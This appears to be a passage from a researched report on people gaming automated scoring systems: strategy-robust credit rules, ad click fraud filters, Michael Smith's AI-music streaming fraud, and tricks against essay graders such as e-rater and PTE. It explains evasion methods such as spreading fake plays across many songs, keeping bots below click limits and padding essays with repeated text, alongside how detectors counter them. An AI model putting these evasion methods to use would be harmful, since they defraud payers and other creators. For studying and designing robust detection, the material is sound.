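Disclosing the standard rule raised its error from $3.78 to $4.64, a loss of 23%. A payer who disclosed the rule and also switched to the strategy-robust version would have an error of $4.13, a loss of 9.3% relative to the secret standard rule. Disclosure raised the strategy-robust rule's own error by about 11%. The 23% and 9.3% figures are imprecise, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. In an earlier version from 2020, Björkegren and colleagues put the loss with the strategy-robust rule at about 8%. The appendix to the journal version, which EconPapers lists in the ninth issue of the 2026 *American Economic Review*, repeats the dollar errors from 2025.

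When both rules were public, the strategy-robust rule had an 11% smaller error than the standard rule, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5%, which could easily be due to chance. If nobody had responded to the rules, the strategy-robust rule would have done only about 2% worse than the standard one.

Predictions based on the measured costs were accurate for the strategy-robust rule's error but greatly overstated the damage to the standard rule. If participants had exploited the standard rule to the same degree that they had changed single habits for money in the earlier weeks, its error would have more than doubled. Perhaps they found three inputs at once harder to handle, or the rates were too low to hold their attention. In either case, the 23% comes from participants who left a good deal of money unclaimed.

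When the researchers removed the unexplained part of the differences in skill from their model, it ranked the disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody games. This supports the theoretical claim that scores become less accurate more because people game them unequally than because people game them at all.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the sizes of these effects. First, Björkegren and colleagues preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially, which was not a criterion in their registered plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation, so the advantage of the strategy-robust rule would probably be smaller for a characteristic picked at random. Second, they found that most of the strategy-robust rules had treated differences in skill incorrectly. This error seems to have had little effect, since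 the median rule in use still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from a corrected one.

Another check in the appendix casts more doubt on the 23%. It excludes participants who had already earned money for the same habits in earlier weeks, because that practice might have affected how they responded. Without them, the disclosed standard rule had an error of $4.68 and the disclosed strategy-robust rule $4.11, much the same as before. But the error of the secret standard rule rose to $5.12, so disclosure no longer appeared to increase the error, though the $5.12 figure is noisy, with a standard error of $0.45. The evidence that the strategy-robust rule does better under disclosure is therefore stronger than the evidence that disclosure increases error.

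The phone data also contained little information about some of the characteristics. A regression on ten phone habits explained 2.6% of the variation in income, which reduces the typical error by only about 1% compared with paying everyone the same amount. When a score is that weak, even mild gaming can cancel its benefit. A lender with a more predictive score has more accuracy to lose but could also tolerate some gaming before the score became useless.

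### Small sums and short weeks

Random assignment separates the effect of incentives and disclosure from other things that might change how people use their phones. The experiment also gives the cost of manipulation in money, which an operator's own records rarely do. But participants had six days to respond to each challenge, and average payouts under the disclosed rules were less than $4. The app gave different people different rules and changed them every week, so a trick one participant discovered was little use to others.

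Outside the experiment, a rule may stay in place for months, and a successful trick can pay far more. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 news report about a con artist who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. Participants in the Nairobi study had neither the time nor the motive to try anything similar.

Organised advice would also change manipulation costs. If someone sold software that placed calls automatically, the cost of changing the number of calls would fall sharply for its customers and stay the same for everyone else. A strategy-robust rule fitted to the old costs would then put too much weight on calls. Because underestimating gaming is the worse mistake, it is safer to treat measurements from a short, low-stakes trial as an upper limit on manipulation costs than as a best guess.

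### Cheaper substitutes for the experiment

Few payers could run 19 weeks of trials before setting a rule, so the researchers used their measurements to simulate some cheaper approaches. For income, a standard rule would have an error of $3.88 if it were disclosed, while a strategy-robust rule based on the measured costs would have an error of $3.59. Using costs guessed by survey respondents instead gave an error of $3.64. The guesses were poor overall, but using them still achieved about four fifths of the improvement for income, though it gave no improvement for intelligence.

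Another option is to drop the inputs that people can most easily change. According to Björkegren and colleagues, a standard regression limited to the half of the habits that were hardest to change had a simulated error of $3.60 for income, almost as low as the strategy-robust rule's. Using only the hardest quarter raised the error slightly because it also removed useful information. For intelligence, neither restriction helped. The simulations relied on measurements of how hard each habit was to change, and a payer without them would have to guess.

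In simulations with the measured costs, retraining a standard rule about four times brought its performance close to that of the strategy-robust rule. With further retraining, performance declined slightly for income, but for intelligence it fell below its level before any retraining.

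## Ad clicks and music streams: operators' records and court cases

The participants in Nairobi could earn a few dollars over six days. Advertising networks and music services have for many years paid strangers sums large enough to live on, based on automatic counts. Nobody randomly assigned these people to a payment rule, so most of the evidence comes from operators' descriptions of their own filters and from court papers, with an occasional test by outsiders.

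### Who gains from a false click

Under pay-per-click billing, an advertiser sets the most it will pay for a click and usually a daily budget. Showing the ad costs nothing, but every click the network accepts as valid takes money out of the budget. As with the recipe site, the website owner gets a share of that money and so has a reason to send bots to click.

A competitor can also gain from false clicks. If a florist pays $2 a click and has a budget of $50 a day, a rival can use up the budget with 25 false clicks early in the morning, and the florist's ads will not appear again until the next day. The rival earns nothing from the network, so cutting off payments to dishonest websites does not deter this kind of attack.

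The network has mixed incentives. It keeps its commission on every false click it fails to catch, so a lax filter earns it more in the short run. But advertisers can compare their spending with their sales. If a real customer's click is worth $1 to a shop and a fifth of its clicks are false, the average click is worth 80 cents, and a shop that works this out will bid less. Honest websites in the network then earn less too.

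Many worthless ad clicks are not fraudulent. Search engines' crawlers follow links, and people tap an ad by accident or click it twice. Advertisers don't want to pay for these clicks either, so a click filter has to remove them along with the fraudulent ones.

### Microsoft's filters in the years to 2014

*Click Fraud Detection*, published online in November 2014, covers five years of filtering on Microsoft's advertising platform. The paper is now dated, but operators have seldom disclosed as much about how attackers behaved.

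Microsoft used a fast filter and a slower one, and the slower one determined the final billing. A filter that must judge a click at once can use only data from before that click. If a computer clicks on 40 ads in an afternoon, the first few clicks look ordinary, and only a filter that runs later can recognise them as part of a series. Delay therefore improves accuracy, and it does the advertiser little harm as long as the decision comes before the invoice.

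After filtering, 82.6% of clicks were billable. The remaining 17.4% included harmless crawlers and accidents as well as fraud, so it is not a fraud rate.

The designers chose a large set of readable rules over one opaque model. One rule might reject clicks from any machine that has already clicked on more than a certain number of ads that day. When an advertiser or a website owner disputes a decision, staff can find the rule responsible. If a rule turns out to reject real customers, they can withdraw it without disturbing the others, and they can add a rule for a new attack without refitting the whole system. Being able to trace mistakes matters because the system scores about a billion events every hour, so even a rare mistake affects many people.

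Attackers can also work out the limits that simple rules set and stay below them. Microsoft found that botnets, networks of computers that an attacker controls remotely, kept each machine below 15 to 20 clicks a day. Their operators may have discovered roughly where a limit was, or just copied the habits of ordinary users.

Even a limit that attackers know about makes manipulation harder. Someone who wants 10,000 false clicks a day needs only ten machines if each can make 1,000 clicks, but 500 if each must stop at 20. The filter forces the attacker to use fifty times as many machines, even if it never identifies any of them.

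Microsoft also scored the same traffic by many overlapping keys, which are the attributes the system groups clicks by, such as the machine, the website or the advertiser. Each additional key makes the attacker spread the clicks across another attribute. The 500 computers in the example look unremarkable when clicks are grouped by machine, but grouping by website may reveal 10,000 extra clicks on a site that used to get 300. The attacker can spread the clicks over more websites, but must then control those sites or share the proceeds with their owners. Even then, the machines may stand out because they keep visiting the same odd collection of pages.

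Each added rule can reject more good clicks. Ten rules that each wrongly reject 0.5% of real customers' clicks would together reject 4.9% if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, which keeps the total lower.

### Keeping the verdict from the attacker

Microsoft kept serving ads to visitors it suspected of being bots. Withholding the ads would have immediately shown an attacker that the filter had flagged the bot. The attacker could then have changed one detail at a time, such as the bot's browser version or the pause between clicks, until the ads came back. Hundreds of these trials might take an hour and cost almost nothing.

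If the ads keep appearing and the network quietly declines to bill the clicks, the attacker has to wait for the payment. Even then they see only a total, which mixes the results of many machines and many tricks. A bot may have made thousands of clicks by that time, but its owner has learned very little from them. Withholding feedback thus reduces the number of useful attempts per month without limiting the number of clicks. (In AI training the reward is itself the feedback, so this defence is harder to copy there.)

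Publishers (website owners) can eventually learn something about the filtering from their payments, especially when those fall to zero. Four publishers left within a week of Microsoft filtering all their traffic, which suggests that they were watching their earnings closely and had no other reason to stay. Their departure doesn't prove that they were dishonest, because an honest publisher whose income had suddenly vanished would leave too. Filtering most of a suspect's clicks instead of all of them would have left the suspect uncertain for longer, but it would have meant paying for some false clicks.

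Microsoft also saw new strains of attack appear after it introduced countermeasures, as the theory of retraining predicts. This is good evidence that attackers adapted, but weaker evidence of how quickly they did so, since some strains may have been running for months before Microsoft noticed them, and others may have been in preparation before the countermeasures were introduced.

### What a filter's own numbers can't settle

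An operator knows how many clicks it rejected but not how many false ones it accepted. Suppose a network rejects 17 million of 100 million clicks one month and 8 million the next. The attackers may have given up, or they may have found a way to avoid detection. Both explanations fit the network's records, and a company that wants to reassure its customers will prefer the first.

Sales provide a partial check on the filter, since bots rarely buy anything. If the clicks it rejects almost never lead to a purchase, the filter is probably right about most of them. But this check works poorly for campaigns meant only to raise brand awareness, and if the advertiser counts completed forms or newsletter sign-ups, a bot can be programmed to produce those.

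Another way to get independent evidence is to plant clicks whose origin is known. *Clicktok* (2019) notes that some fraud software reuses real people's click patterns, and proposes that an ad network inject a pattern of bait clicks into a user's device. If malicious software on the device copies the pattern, the network can recognise it later because no real person produced it. The paper also proposes searching the network's traffic for repeated patterns without planting any. Both methods detect only fraud that reuses old clicks, so they would miss a bot that generates new ones.

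Google's recent claims have the same weakness as other operators' figures. The 40% reduction that Bjorke reported covers December 2023 to October 2024 and applies only to invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive ad serving, and he did not disclose what share of all invalid traffic that was. Language models could plausibly help most with this kind of traffic. If an app puts an ad where a player is about to tap, the click comes from a real person on a real phone and doesn't look automated. The evidence is in the app's layout, and older filters were bad at reading pages and layouts. Bjorke also confirmed that Google doesn't charge for traffic it finds invalid "even if an ad serves", so showing an ad and billing for it remain separate decisions, as they were at Microsoft.

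### The bots that verification firms missed

A 2025 dispute centred on that separation. Many large advertisers pay verification firms to keep their ads away from bots. When a person or a bot opens a web page, an automated auction sells the ad space in a fraction of a second. A pre-bid filter flags visitors that look like bots so that the advertiser's software doesn't bid. A post-bid filter examines the traffic after the auction and removes invalid showings from the count the advertiser pays for.

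Adalytics, a firm that analyses advertising data for brands, tested these services from outside in *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published in March 2025. It obtained records from three bots that had crawled more than two million websites over more than seven years for legitimate purposes such as academic research and computer security. Every visit in the records came from a bot, so Adalytics knew the right answer in each case, which is rare in this field.

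The clearest result concerned Integral Ad Science, a verification firm whose tool for publishers labels page visits as human or not. Some bots declared themselves in the line of text that a browser uses to identify itself to a website. The tool labelled 17% of their visits as human, compared with 77% of visits by bots that did not declare themselves. These percentages are false positive rates, which here means the share of bot visits that the tool labelled as human. The tool labelled some visits both ways.

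Adalytics also found that ads from thousands of brands had reached the bots. The US Navy's ads contained code that referred to a bot-avoidance service from DoubleVerify, another verification firm, but some still went to bots that identified themselves as bots and ran in Google's data centres.

The firms objected. DoubleVerify replied that one of the three bots, URLScan, never announces itself and accounted for over 90% of the examples, although Adalytics had described its study as covering declared bots. URLScan's chief executive told the firm that announcing the scanner "would defeat the purpose of the tool". This criticism of the headline is fair, but it applies less to the test of Integral Ad Science's tool, because Adalytics calculated separate rates for declared and undeclared bots, and the tool did far worse on the undeclared ones.

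DoubleVerify's other objection matters more for billing. According to Campaign Asia, the firm said it followed industry standards by removing sophisticated invalid traffic before the bid and general invalid traffic, which includes declared crawlers, afterwards. DoubleVerify argued that a declared bot may be shown an ad, then, without the advertiser having to pay for it. Integral Ad Science, in its own reply, described another category of showings, which it first flags as having reduced value and may later reclassify as invalid. An observer who sees an ad reach a bot therefore can't tell what the final bill will be.

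Adalytics had log files and invoices from several large advertisers suggesting that they had paid for ads served to declared bots. But the trade publication AdExchanger considered it unclear whether the affected advertisers had been charged for the bot traffic in the larger datasets. Three of its buying-side sources pointed out that advertisers pay for the pre-bid filter anyway, as part of the price per thousand ads shown. An advertiser refunded for an ad shown to a bot has therefore still paid for the filter that was supposed to prevent it.

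Keeping secret which traffic a filter flags makes the filter harder for attackers to evade, but it also makes it hard for researchers to evaluate. If networks refused to serve ads to suspected bots, both researchers and criminals could measure how well the filters work by sending bots of their own.

Both sides in this dispute had something to sell. Adalytics works for advertisers who suspect waste, and DoubleVerify accused it of promoting its own services, which had no certification for accuracy. Even so, the test measured the truth more reliably than the firms' own statistics do. It doesn't measure how much fraud gets through, because none of the three bots was built for fraud. A criminal's bot, which tries to look human, might do even better than 77%. On the other hand, a verification firm may focus on catching bots that make money for someone and give little attention to a research crawler.

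The bots in the test weren't trying to game the filters. More than a dozen industry sources interviewed for AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* agreed that this kind of traffic is among the easiest to spot. One possible explanation they gave was that the verification firms were using outdated tables of internet addresses. If so, the filters failed because nobody had updated the tables, and a better learning algorithm would not have helped.

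Keeping such lists current is becoming harder. MediaPost's *Publishers, Beware* reported that DoubleVerify measured an 86% rise in general invalid traffic in the second half of 2024, mainly because of crawlers and scrapers that gather data for AI companies. These bots distort the counts even though they don't target the ads.

### Why the loss totals deserve suspicion

Adalytics collected several estimates of what ad fraud costs advertisers, and they vary too widely to all be right. The World Federation of Advertisers expected ad fraud to exceed $50 billion a year by 2025. The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, repeated Juniper Research's estimate of $51 million a day for 2019 (about $19 billion a year), along with a forecast of $100 billion a year by 2023. For all three figures to hold, losses would have had to grow more than fivefold between 2019 and 2023, then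 fall by about half by 2025.

Lunio, a company that sells protection against invalid clicks, calculated one such total. It found that 8.51% of the clicks it analysed were invalid, multiplied this rate by the world's total spending on digital advertising, more than $740 billion, and concluded that $63 billion "were lost to invalid traffic".

The multiplication has several faults. Advertisers pay for much digital advertising by the number of people who see an ad, so a rate of invalid clicks doesn't apply to it. Invalid clicks may also cluster on cheap ads, so 8.51% of clicks could account for less than 8.51% of the money. Lunio's definition includes accidental clicks and automated scraping, which people don't normally call fraud. Most seriously, the calculation doesn't subtract clicks that the networks had already declined to bill or later refunded. By the same method, the 17.4% of clicks that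 Microsoft filtered out would count as a loss of 17.4% of spending, although the advertisers paid nothing for them.

The share of bad traffic is uncertain. *Clicktok* cites measurement studies in which up to a third of the clicks ad networks supplied could be spam, about four times Lunio's rate. The studies covered different networks in different years and used different definitions, so a trend drawn through their results would mean very little.

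### How Michael Smith spread his plays

Advertisers pay per click, but a music streaming service pays a percentage of its revenue into a common pool each month and divides it among rights holders in proportion to their share of all plays. Suppose the pool is $10 million and there are 2 billion real plays, so each earns half a cent. If someone adds 20 million fake plays, they collect about $99,000, and each real play earns about 1% less. A songwriter who would have received $1,000 gets $990.

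The service pays out $10 million whether or not some listeners are fake, and it also collects subscription fees from the fake ones. Other musicians lose money, but they have no way to notice a missing $10. An advertiser who buys worthless clicks can at least see that sales haven't risen.

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, exploited this arrangement for about seven years. The indictment in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) describes his method. Because he later pleaded guilty to a single count, many of the details remain allegations, though prosecutors took many of them from his own emails.

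Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people in the United States and abroad to open streaming accounts in invented names. He chose family plans because they cost less per user. He obtained debit cards in the names of supposed employees so the accounts would seem to have separate owners. He also routed the accounts' traffic through different private networks to hide that they all operated from his home. Rented cloud computers then played his songs continuously in browser tabs.

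In an email to himself in October 2017, Smith estimated his streaming royalties. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 streaming accounts on each, or 1,040 in all. Each could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 daily plays. At half a cent per play, he expected $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. That is about $95 a month for each streaming account, many times the price of a subscription.

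He owned too few songs. If 661,440 daily plays were spread across 200 songs, each would get about 3,300 plays a day, without fans to account for them. In October 2018 he wrote to two collaborators that "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". That December he wrote that they needed many songs quickly to get around the platforms' new anti-fraud policies. He had already tried using a publicist's catalogue and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough music.

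The head of an AI music company supplied the rest. In February 2019, the company agreed to deliver between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of streaming revenue, whichever was greater. Smith gave the songs and their artists randomly generated names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball". By June 2019 he was reporting 88 million plays and about $110,000 a month, and asking for another 10,000 songs so that he could spread the plays more thinly.

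In a February 2024 email, he wrote that the music had generated more than 4 billion plays and $12 million since 2019, which is about 0.3 cents a play. Prosecutors were wrong to claim that a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would come to only a couple per song. Over 50,000 songs, it would be 20,000 each. But over five years that is only 11 plays a day per song, which is low enough to attract little attention.

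Spreading the plays hid them from any system that looked for suspicious songs. The same traffic should have looked very strange when grouped by account, as Microsoft's overlapping keys would have done. An account that plays 636 songs a day starts a new one about every 2.3 minutes, day and night. The false names, separate cards and private networks made it harder to connect accounts with each other, but they didn't make any single account's listening look human. The royalties also went to the same person, however many invented artists were used.

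### Five years of warnings

The platforms' filters did notice Smith, and quite early. The indictment records four occasions on which a company or a royalty body challenged him.

| Date | What happened | How Smith's side responded |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | A distributor, which passes music on to the platforms, flagged one song for signs of streaming abuse | Denied any intention of fraud and asked it to release the song anyway |
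| October 2018 | The same distributor passed on reports of abuse from several platforms and planned to remove his releases | Denied fraud and asked how to appeal |
| March 2019 | A platform told another distributor that it believed Smith had committed fraud | Denied it, demanded proof and asked for his music back |
| March and April 2023 | The Mechanical Licensing Collective stopped his royalties | Denied manipulation and said that he had written the songs himself |

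The Mechanical Licensing Collective is a non-profit body that collects and distributes certain songwriting royalties from American streaming services. The Washington Times (2024) quoted its chief executive as saying that the collective had "identified and challenged the alleged misconduct" and withheld the payments. The indictment contains no account of what made the collective suspicious.

Smith sent his email about needing many more songs seven months after the first warning. If he kept up the rate he had calculated in 2017, his bots made about 140 million plays in that time. He adapted fairly slowly in calendar time and very slowly in number of plays, but he needed only a general idea of what had gone wrong. In May 2019 he told a collaborator, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down." The removal of a song was a clear signal, and Microsoft had avoided giving that kind of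 signal by continuing to serve ads.

The companies were more guarded with their evidence. Smith complained to one platform that it had accused him without proof, and his representative made a similar complaint about the collective. Withholding evidence, like Google's silence about single clicks, kept useful details from a cheat, but it would also have left an innocent musician unable to answer the charge.

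Detection alone failed to stop Smith because no single company controlled all the payments. When one distributor became suspicious, he could work with another. In March 2023, the month the collective began to challenge him, he assured a Florida distributor that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming. The collective could withhold only the royalties that passed through it, while the money for recordings reached him through platforms and distributors. By contrast, an ad network that both filters clicks and pays the publisher can withhold payment for the clicks it rejects.

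The scheme was also cheap to run. Prosecutors said Smith obtained more than $10 million in all. Between about 2020 and 2023, he spent $1.3 million of the proceeds on the debit cards that paid for the accounts and on otherwise promoting the scheme. His collaborators took a further share. Beyond these expenses, he faced only the risk of punishment, which for years appeared small.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. The maximum sentence was five years. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

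Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, described the case as the first conviction for streaming fraud in the United States, though Denmark had already punished an offender. Prosecutors had asked for a sentence closer to four years, while Smith's lawyers wanted no prison term. They argued that the scheme had barely affected other musicians, which is true of each individual musician but not of the royalty pool as a whole. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people attempt this kind of fraud because they see little legal risk. Smith's history fits that explanation, since the judge sentenced him more than eight years after a distributor first questioned one of his songs.

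## Essay graders: trick essays and memorised templates

Candidates seldom earn money directly from an essay score, but it helps decide who gets a visa, a job or a university place, which can be worth far more to them than the proceeds of a few thousand false clicks. Unlike Michael Smith, they can't leave the work to rented computers. They have to write the text themselves, usually supervised and timed, so a trick is useful only if they can remember it.

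### Fitting a grader to human marks

The best documented grader is e-rater, which Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed and uses on the essays in the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. To build a grader like this, researchers collect essays that people have marked, measure features of each one, and run a regression to find the weights that best predict the human marks. A new essay's score is the weighted sum of its features. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists grammar errors, sophisticated vocabulary, word length and sentence variety among e-rater's features.

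Some of these features are very simple. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that e-rater measures organisation as the logarithm of the number of discourse units, passages that each do one job, such as stating a main point. It measures development as the logarithm of their average length. An essay with six units of 40 words has an organisation value of 1.79 and a development value of 3.69. Pasting in a second copy of the whole text raises organisation to 2.48 and leaves development unchanged. If organisation has a positive weight, the score goes up although the essay contains nothing new.

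The method works well for ordinary essays. ETS's *GRE compendium*, a collection of research on the test, reports on 113 questions that asked candidates to take a position on an issue. Two human raters' marks had an average correlation of 0.74, while e-rater's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a human rater's. That version of e-rater ignored the topic. Adding two features for topical vocabulary raised the correlation only to 0.80.

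The researchers inferred that human raters gave little weight to content. Another explanation is that people who write accurate, varied sentences also tend to argue well, so form predicts the mark even when raters care about the argument. In that case, the prediction will fail when someone writes accurate, varied sentences without a good argument.

### Essays written to fool e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked each of 27 people to write some essays that e-rater would score higher than they deserved and some that it would score lower. The participants included students, linguistics professors and some of ETS's own assessment specialists. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including some of the cue words it looked for. Two trained raters, who didn't know what each writer intended, marked the same essays.

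Writers predicted that 30 of the 63 essays would score too high, and 26 of those did. Twenty scored at least a point above their human marks on a six-point scale, and three of them scored three or more points above. Only 10 of 24 attempts to get too low a score worked. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, with or without small changes of wording. Rambling or illogical essays also did well if they used relevant words and complex sentences. NCTE (2013), the American association of English teachers, adds that in some essays e-rater gave top scores, the writer had merely agreed with the question instead of analysing it.

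The participants wrote fewer than three essays each on average, so they needed very little trial and error. They had a description of the rule, as the players in the theoretical models do. Most exam candidates know less about the grader and less about language, so the 87% success rate is a poor estimate of how often they could succeed.

ETS later added flags that send repetitive essays to human raters, but the weakness has persisted in other graders. Walsh and Ivan (2026) cite recent work in which repeated text inflated scores from graders built on transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models. They also cite studies in which adding stock phrases such as "on the other hand" had an outsized effect on scores.

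A candidate might instead memorise a list of impressive synonyms. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, simulated this by using software to replace up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer ones. According to Cahill and colleagues, between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score, and only a fraction gained. The gains were probably modest because vocabulary is one of many features, and changing a few words affects it only slightly.

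### BABEL and its detector

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been fooling essay-grading software for years. Its defenders replied that an expert could do this but a student could not. *BABEL Generator* describes how Perelman and three collaborators built a program less intelligent than any student to test that claim. BABEL takes a few keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One of its essays includes the question, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

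Perelman submitted BABEL essays to ETS's practice website, where e-rater marks alone. It scored 38 of them between 4 and 6 out of 6, with an average of 5.3. Another essay received a zero and a notice that, at 1,071 words, it was too long for the software to score accurately. The four essays that scored 4 all had fewer than 540 words, and the 16 that scored 6 all had at least 896. Since none of the essays meant anything, length probably explains much of the difference.

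Perelman concluded that the graders don't measure an essential part of communication, and his results strongly support this. He also concluded that teachers could train students to raise their scores with long, meaningless sentences and pretentious words, but he didn't test this on students.

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, responded by building a detector. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A newer version of e-rater that measured coherence lowered many of them to a 3, which was still far too high. The researchers then trained the detector on e-rater's own features to distinguish BABEL essays from real ones with similar scores. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays held out from training.

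They also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams. It flagged 76 according to the paper's abstract, but the detailed results add up to 90, or about one essay in 4,800. Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score, so the detector would have harmed almost no honest candidates.

The detector's perfect accuracy only shows that it can recognise one program with an obvious habit. BABEL uses such rare words that its essays didn't overlap at all with real ones on e-rater's measure of vocabulary. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay mixing nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to catch. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between the words of an essay. It separated BABEL from real writing well on four exam tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on the fifth,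 which asked for a summary of two sources.

The dispute continued after the detector was developed. NEPC's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*, a reposted article by former teacher Peter Greene, reports that e-rater still gave high scores to longer BABEL essays that Perelman made by shuffling together the sentences of two shorter ones. According to *Smart Students, Dumb Algorithms*, the news site Motherboard also submitted two BABEL essays to the practice website, and both scored 4 out of 6. ETS may not have installed the detector on that site.

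Cahill and colleagues also concede that students are unlikely to write such incoherent text in an exam. This limits both the value of the detector and the force of Perelman's attack, because candidates can't easily produce such text. Neither side had measured what candidates could write from memory.

### Human markers as a check

Perelman wrote that e-rater produces one of the two scores on each GRE essay, but ETS says that a person marks every essay and e-rater's score is used only to check that mark. If the two differ by more than half a point, a second person marks the essay and ETS averages the two human marks. A BABEL essay in the real exam would therefore get a second human reading instead of a high score.

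This protection lowers accuracy only slightly and still reduces the need for second readers. ETS expected 41% of essays on an issue and 47% of essays analysing an argument to need one. To measure the effect on accuracy, a researcher took 5,950 people who had sat the writing test twice and used one sitting to predict the result of the other. One human mark with e-rater as a check came within half a point 75.5% of the time. Counting e-rater's score together with the human mark raised this to 77.7%, slightly better than two human raters, so keeping e-rater out of the final score lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The comparison also favours e-rater, because it dates from before 2008, when e-rater had no part in GRE marking and candidates had no reason to write for it.

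Checking a random sample of essays is a weaker safeguard. *Smart Students, Dumb Algorithms* reports that at least 21 American states used software to grade essays in school tests, and that 18 of them had people check a small percentage at random. If a state checked 5% of essays, about 19 out of 20 trick essays would get no human check.

ETS chose its procedure partly because of a pattern among real candidates. On issue essays from mainland China, e-rater's average score was 3.74 and the human average was 3.29. The gap was much smaller for other Asian countries, including Taiwan. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools in mainland China encouraged people to memorise large chunks of generic, correct English, which human raters penalise as off-topic. The gap was smaller on the argument task, where a generic passage is harder to fit in, which supports this explanation.

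A later review of essays from 2009 and 2010 suggests that memorisation was only part of the explanation. Candidates from mainland China wrote longer essays than average and made more language errors, and the reviewers concluded that e-rater gave too much weight to length and too little to errors. ETS developed software to find passages shared between candidates, and wrote more specific questions that a memorised essay would be less likely to answer.

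### Keyword lists in online classes

Pupils have found simpler tricks when a machine marks their answers instantly. In September 2020, users of Edgenuity, an American provider of online classes, discovered that its software marked short answers by looking for keywords. The Independent reported that one pupil got 50 out of 100 for his first short-answer homework. His mother, Dana Simmons, worked out by trial and error that two full sentences followed by a list of possible keywords would earn 100%. She said he went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing".

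Pupils found the same weakness in Edgenuity's grading system. One quoted in Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) took keywords from the article or video a question was about and got perfect scores on all his tests. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reports that some pupils got full marks by copying the question into the answer box. More than 20,000 American schools were using Edgenuity, although short answers were only a small part of the work.

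These accounts come from too few families to estimate how many pupils cheated, but they show that pupils can find in a few attempts a trick that works, if the mark appears quickly and another assignment soon follows. Edgenuity's marker seems to have been much cruder than e-rater, and may have used a list of words instead of a fitted model.

### Templates in PTE Academic

There is a longer record of real candidates gaming PTE Academic, a computer-based English test that people take to qualify for study, work or migration. Software does most of the marking. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the education company Pearson, which owns the test and is therefore judging its own product.

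*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes the most common form of gaming as a memorised script. The essay task requires candidates to write 200 to 300 words on a topic they haven't seen before. The test draws on many topics, so memorising a complete essay for each one is impractical. Candidates can instead memorise one template, with gaps for the topic, and use it on almost any question. One example begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology", followed by a gap and then a promise of arguments on both sides, without naming any.

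Templates also contain features that graders reward. According to *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025), they include advanced vocabulary, linking phrases and varied sentences, with few errors. A candidate with weak English can therefore submit a well-written response, because someone else has already written the difficult parts.

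Candidates also memorise templates for speaking tasks. In one task, they get 25 seconds to study a picture or chart and 40 seconds to describe it. Some recite that they can see colours, shapes and numbers, then list a few of each. Some choose the colours before the exam, whether or not they appear in the picture. Hughes and Clesham point out that such answers don't score especially well. Other coaching advice, such as speaking like a robot or imitating a British accent, rests on false beliefs about the software.

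| Date | Change to PTE Academic |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The test launches with a filter that gives zero to answers that are off-topic, unintelligible or of inadequate length |
| Later years | Templates spread and become harder to distinguish from relevant answers |
| 2022 | Software starts to detect templates and gives zero to answers above a threshold |
| 2024 | People start to mark the content of two speaking tasks alongside the software |
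| August 2025 | Pearson adds two new speaking tasks and expands the use of AI with human experts to detect copied answers |

The original filter caught basic templates that didn't address the question. Later templates left enough space for the topic that a response looked relevant when a marker read it on its own. Hughes and Clesham say the 2022 system followed more than five years of research, so Pearson was studying the problem by about 2017. Nobody has published when candidates first found a template that worked, or how many attempts it took.

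### The gaming score

Since 2022, Pearson's software has given each answer in the essay task and two speaking tasks a gaming score from 0 to 1. A higher score means that a human rater would be more likely to call the answer gamed. Developers first collected known templates, partly by searching large numbers of answers for repeated text. They then trained models on human judgements, using features such as similarity to known templates and the amount of original content. A sliding scale is suitable because even good essays contain some stock phrases, such as "in conclusion". Under the 2022 rules, an answer with a gaming score above a set threshold received zero.

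Before using the system, Pearson tested it on 2,000 essays and 1,000 spoken answers. Two people judged each answer without seeing its gaming score, and they agreed on 1,530 of the essays (76.5%) and 823 of the spoken answers (82.3%). The software flagged 16 essays that both people had considered acceptable, but no such spoken answers. Pearson reviewed the 16 essays, found large amounts of template text in each, and concluded that the software had been right about all of them.

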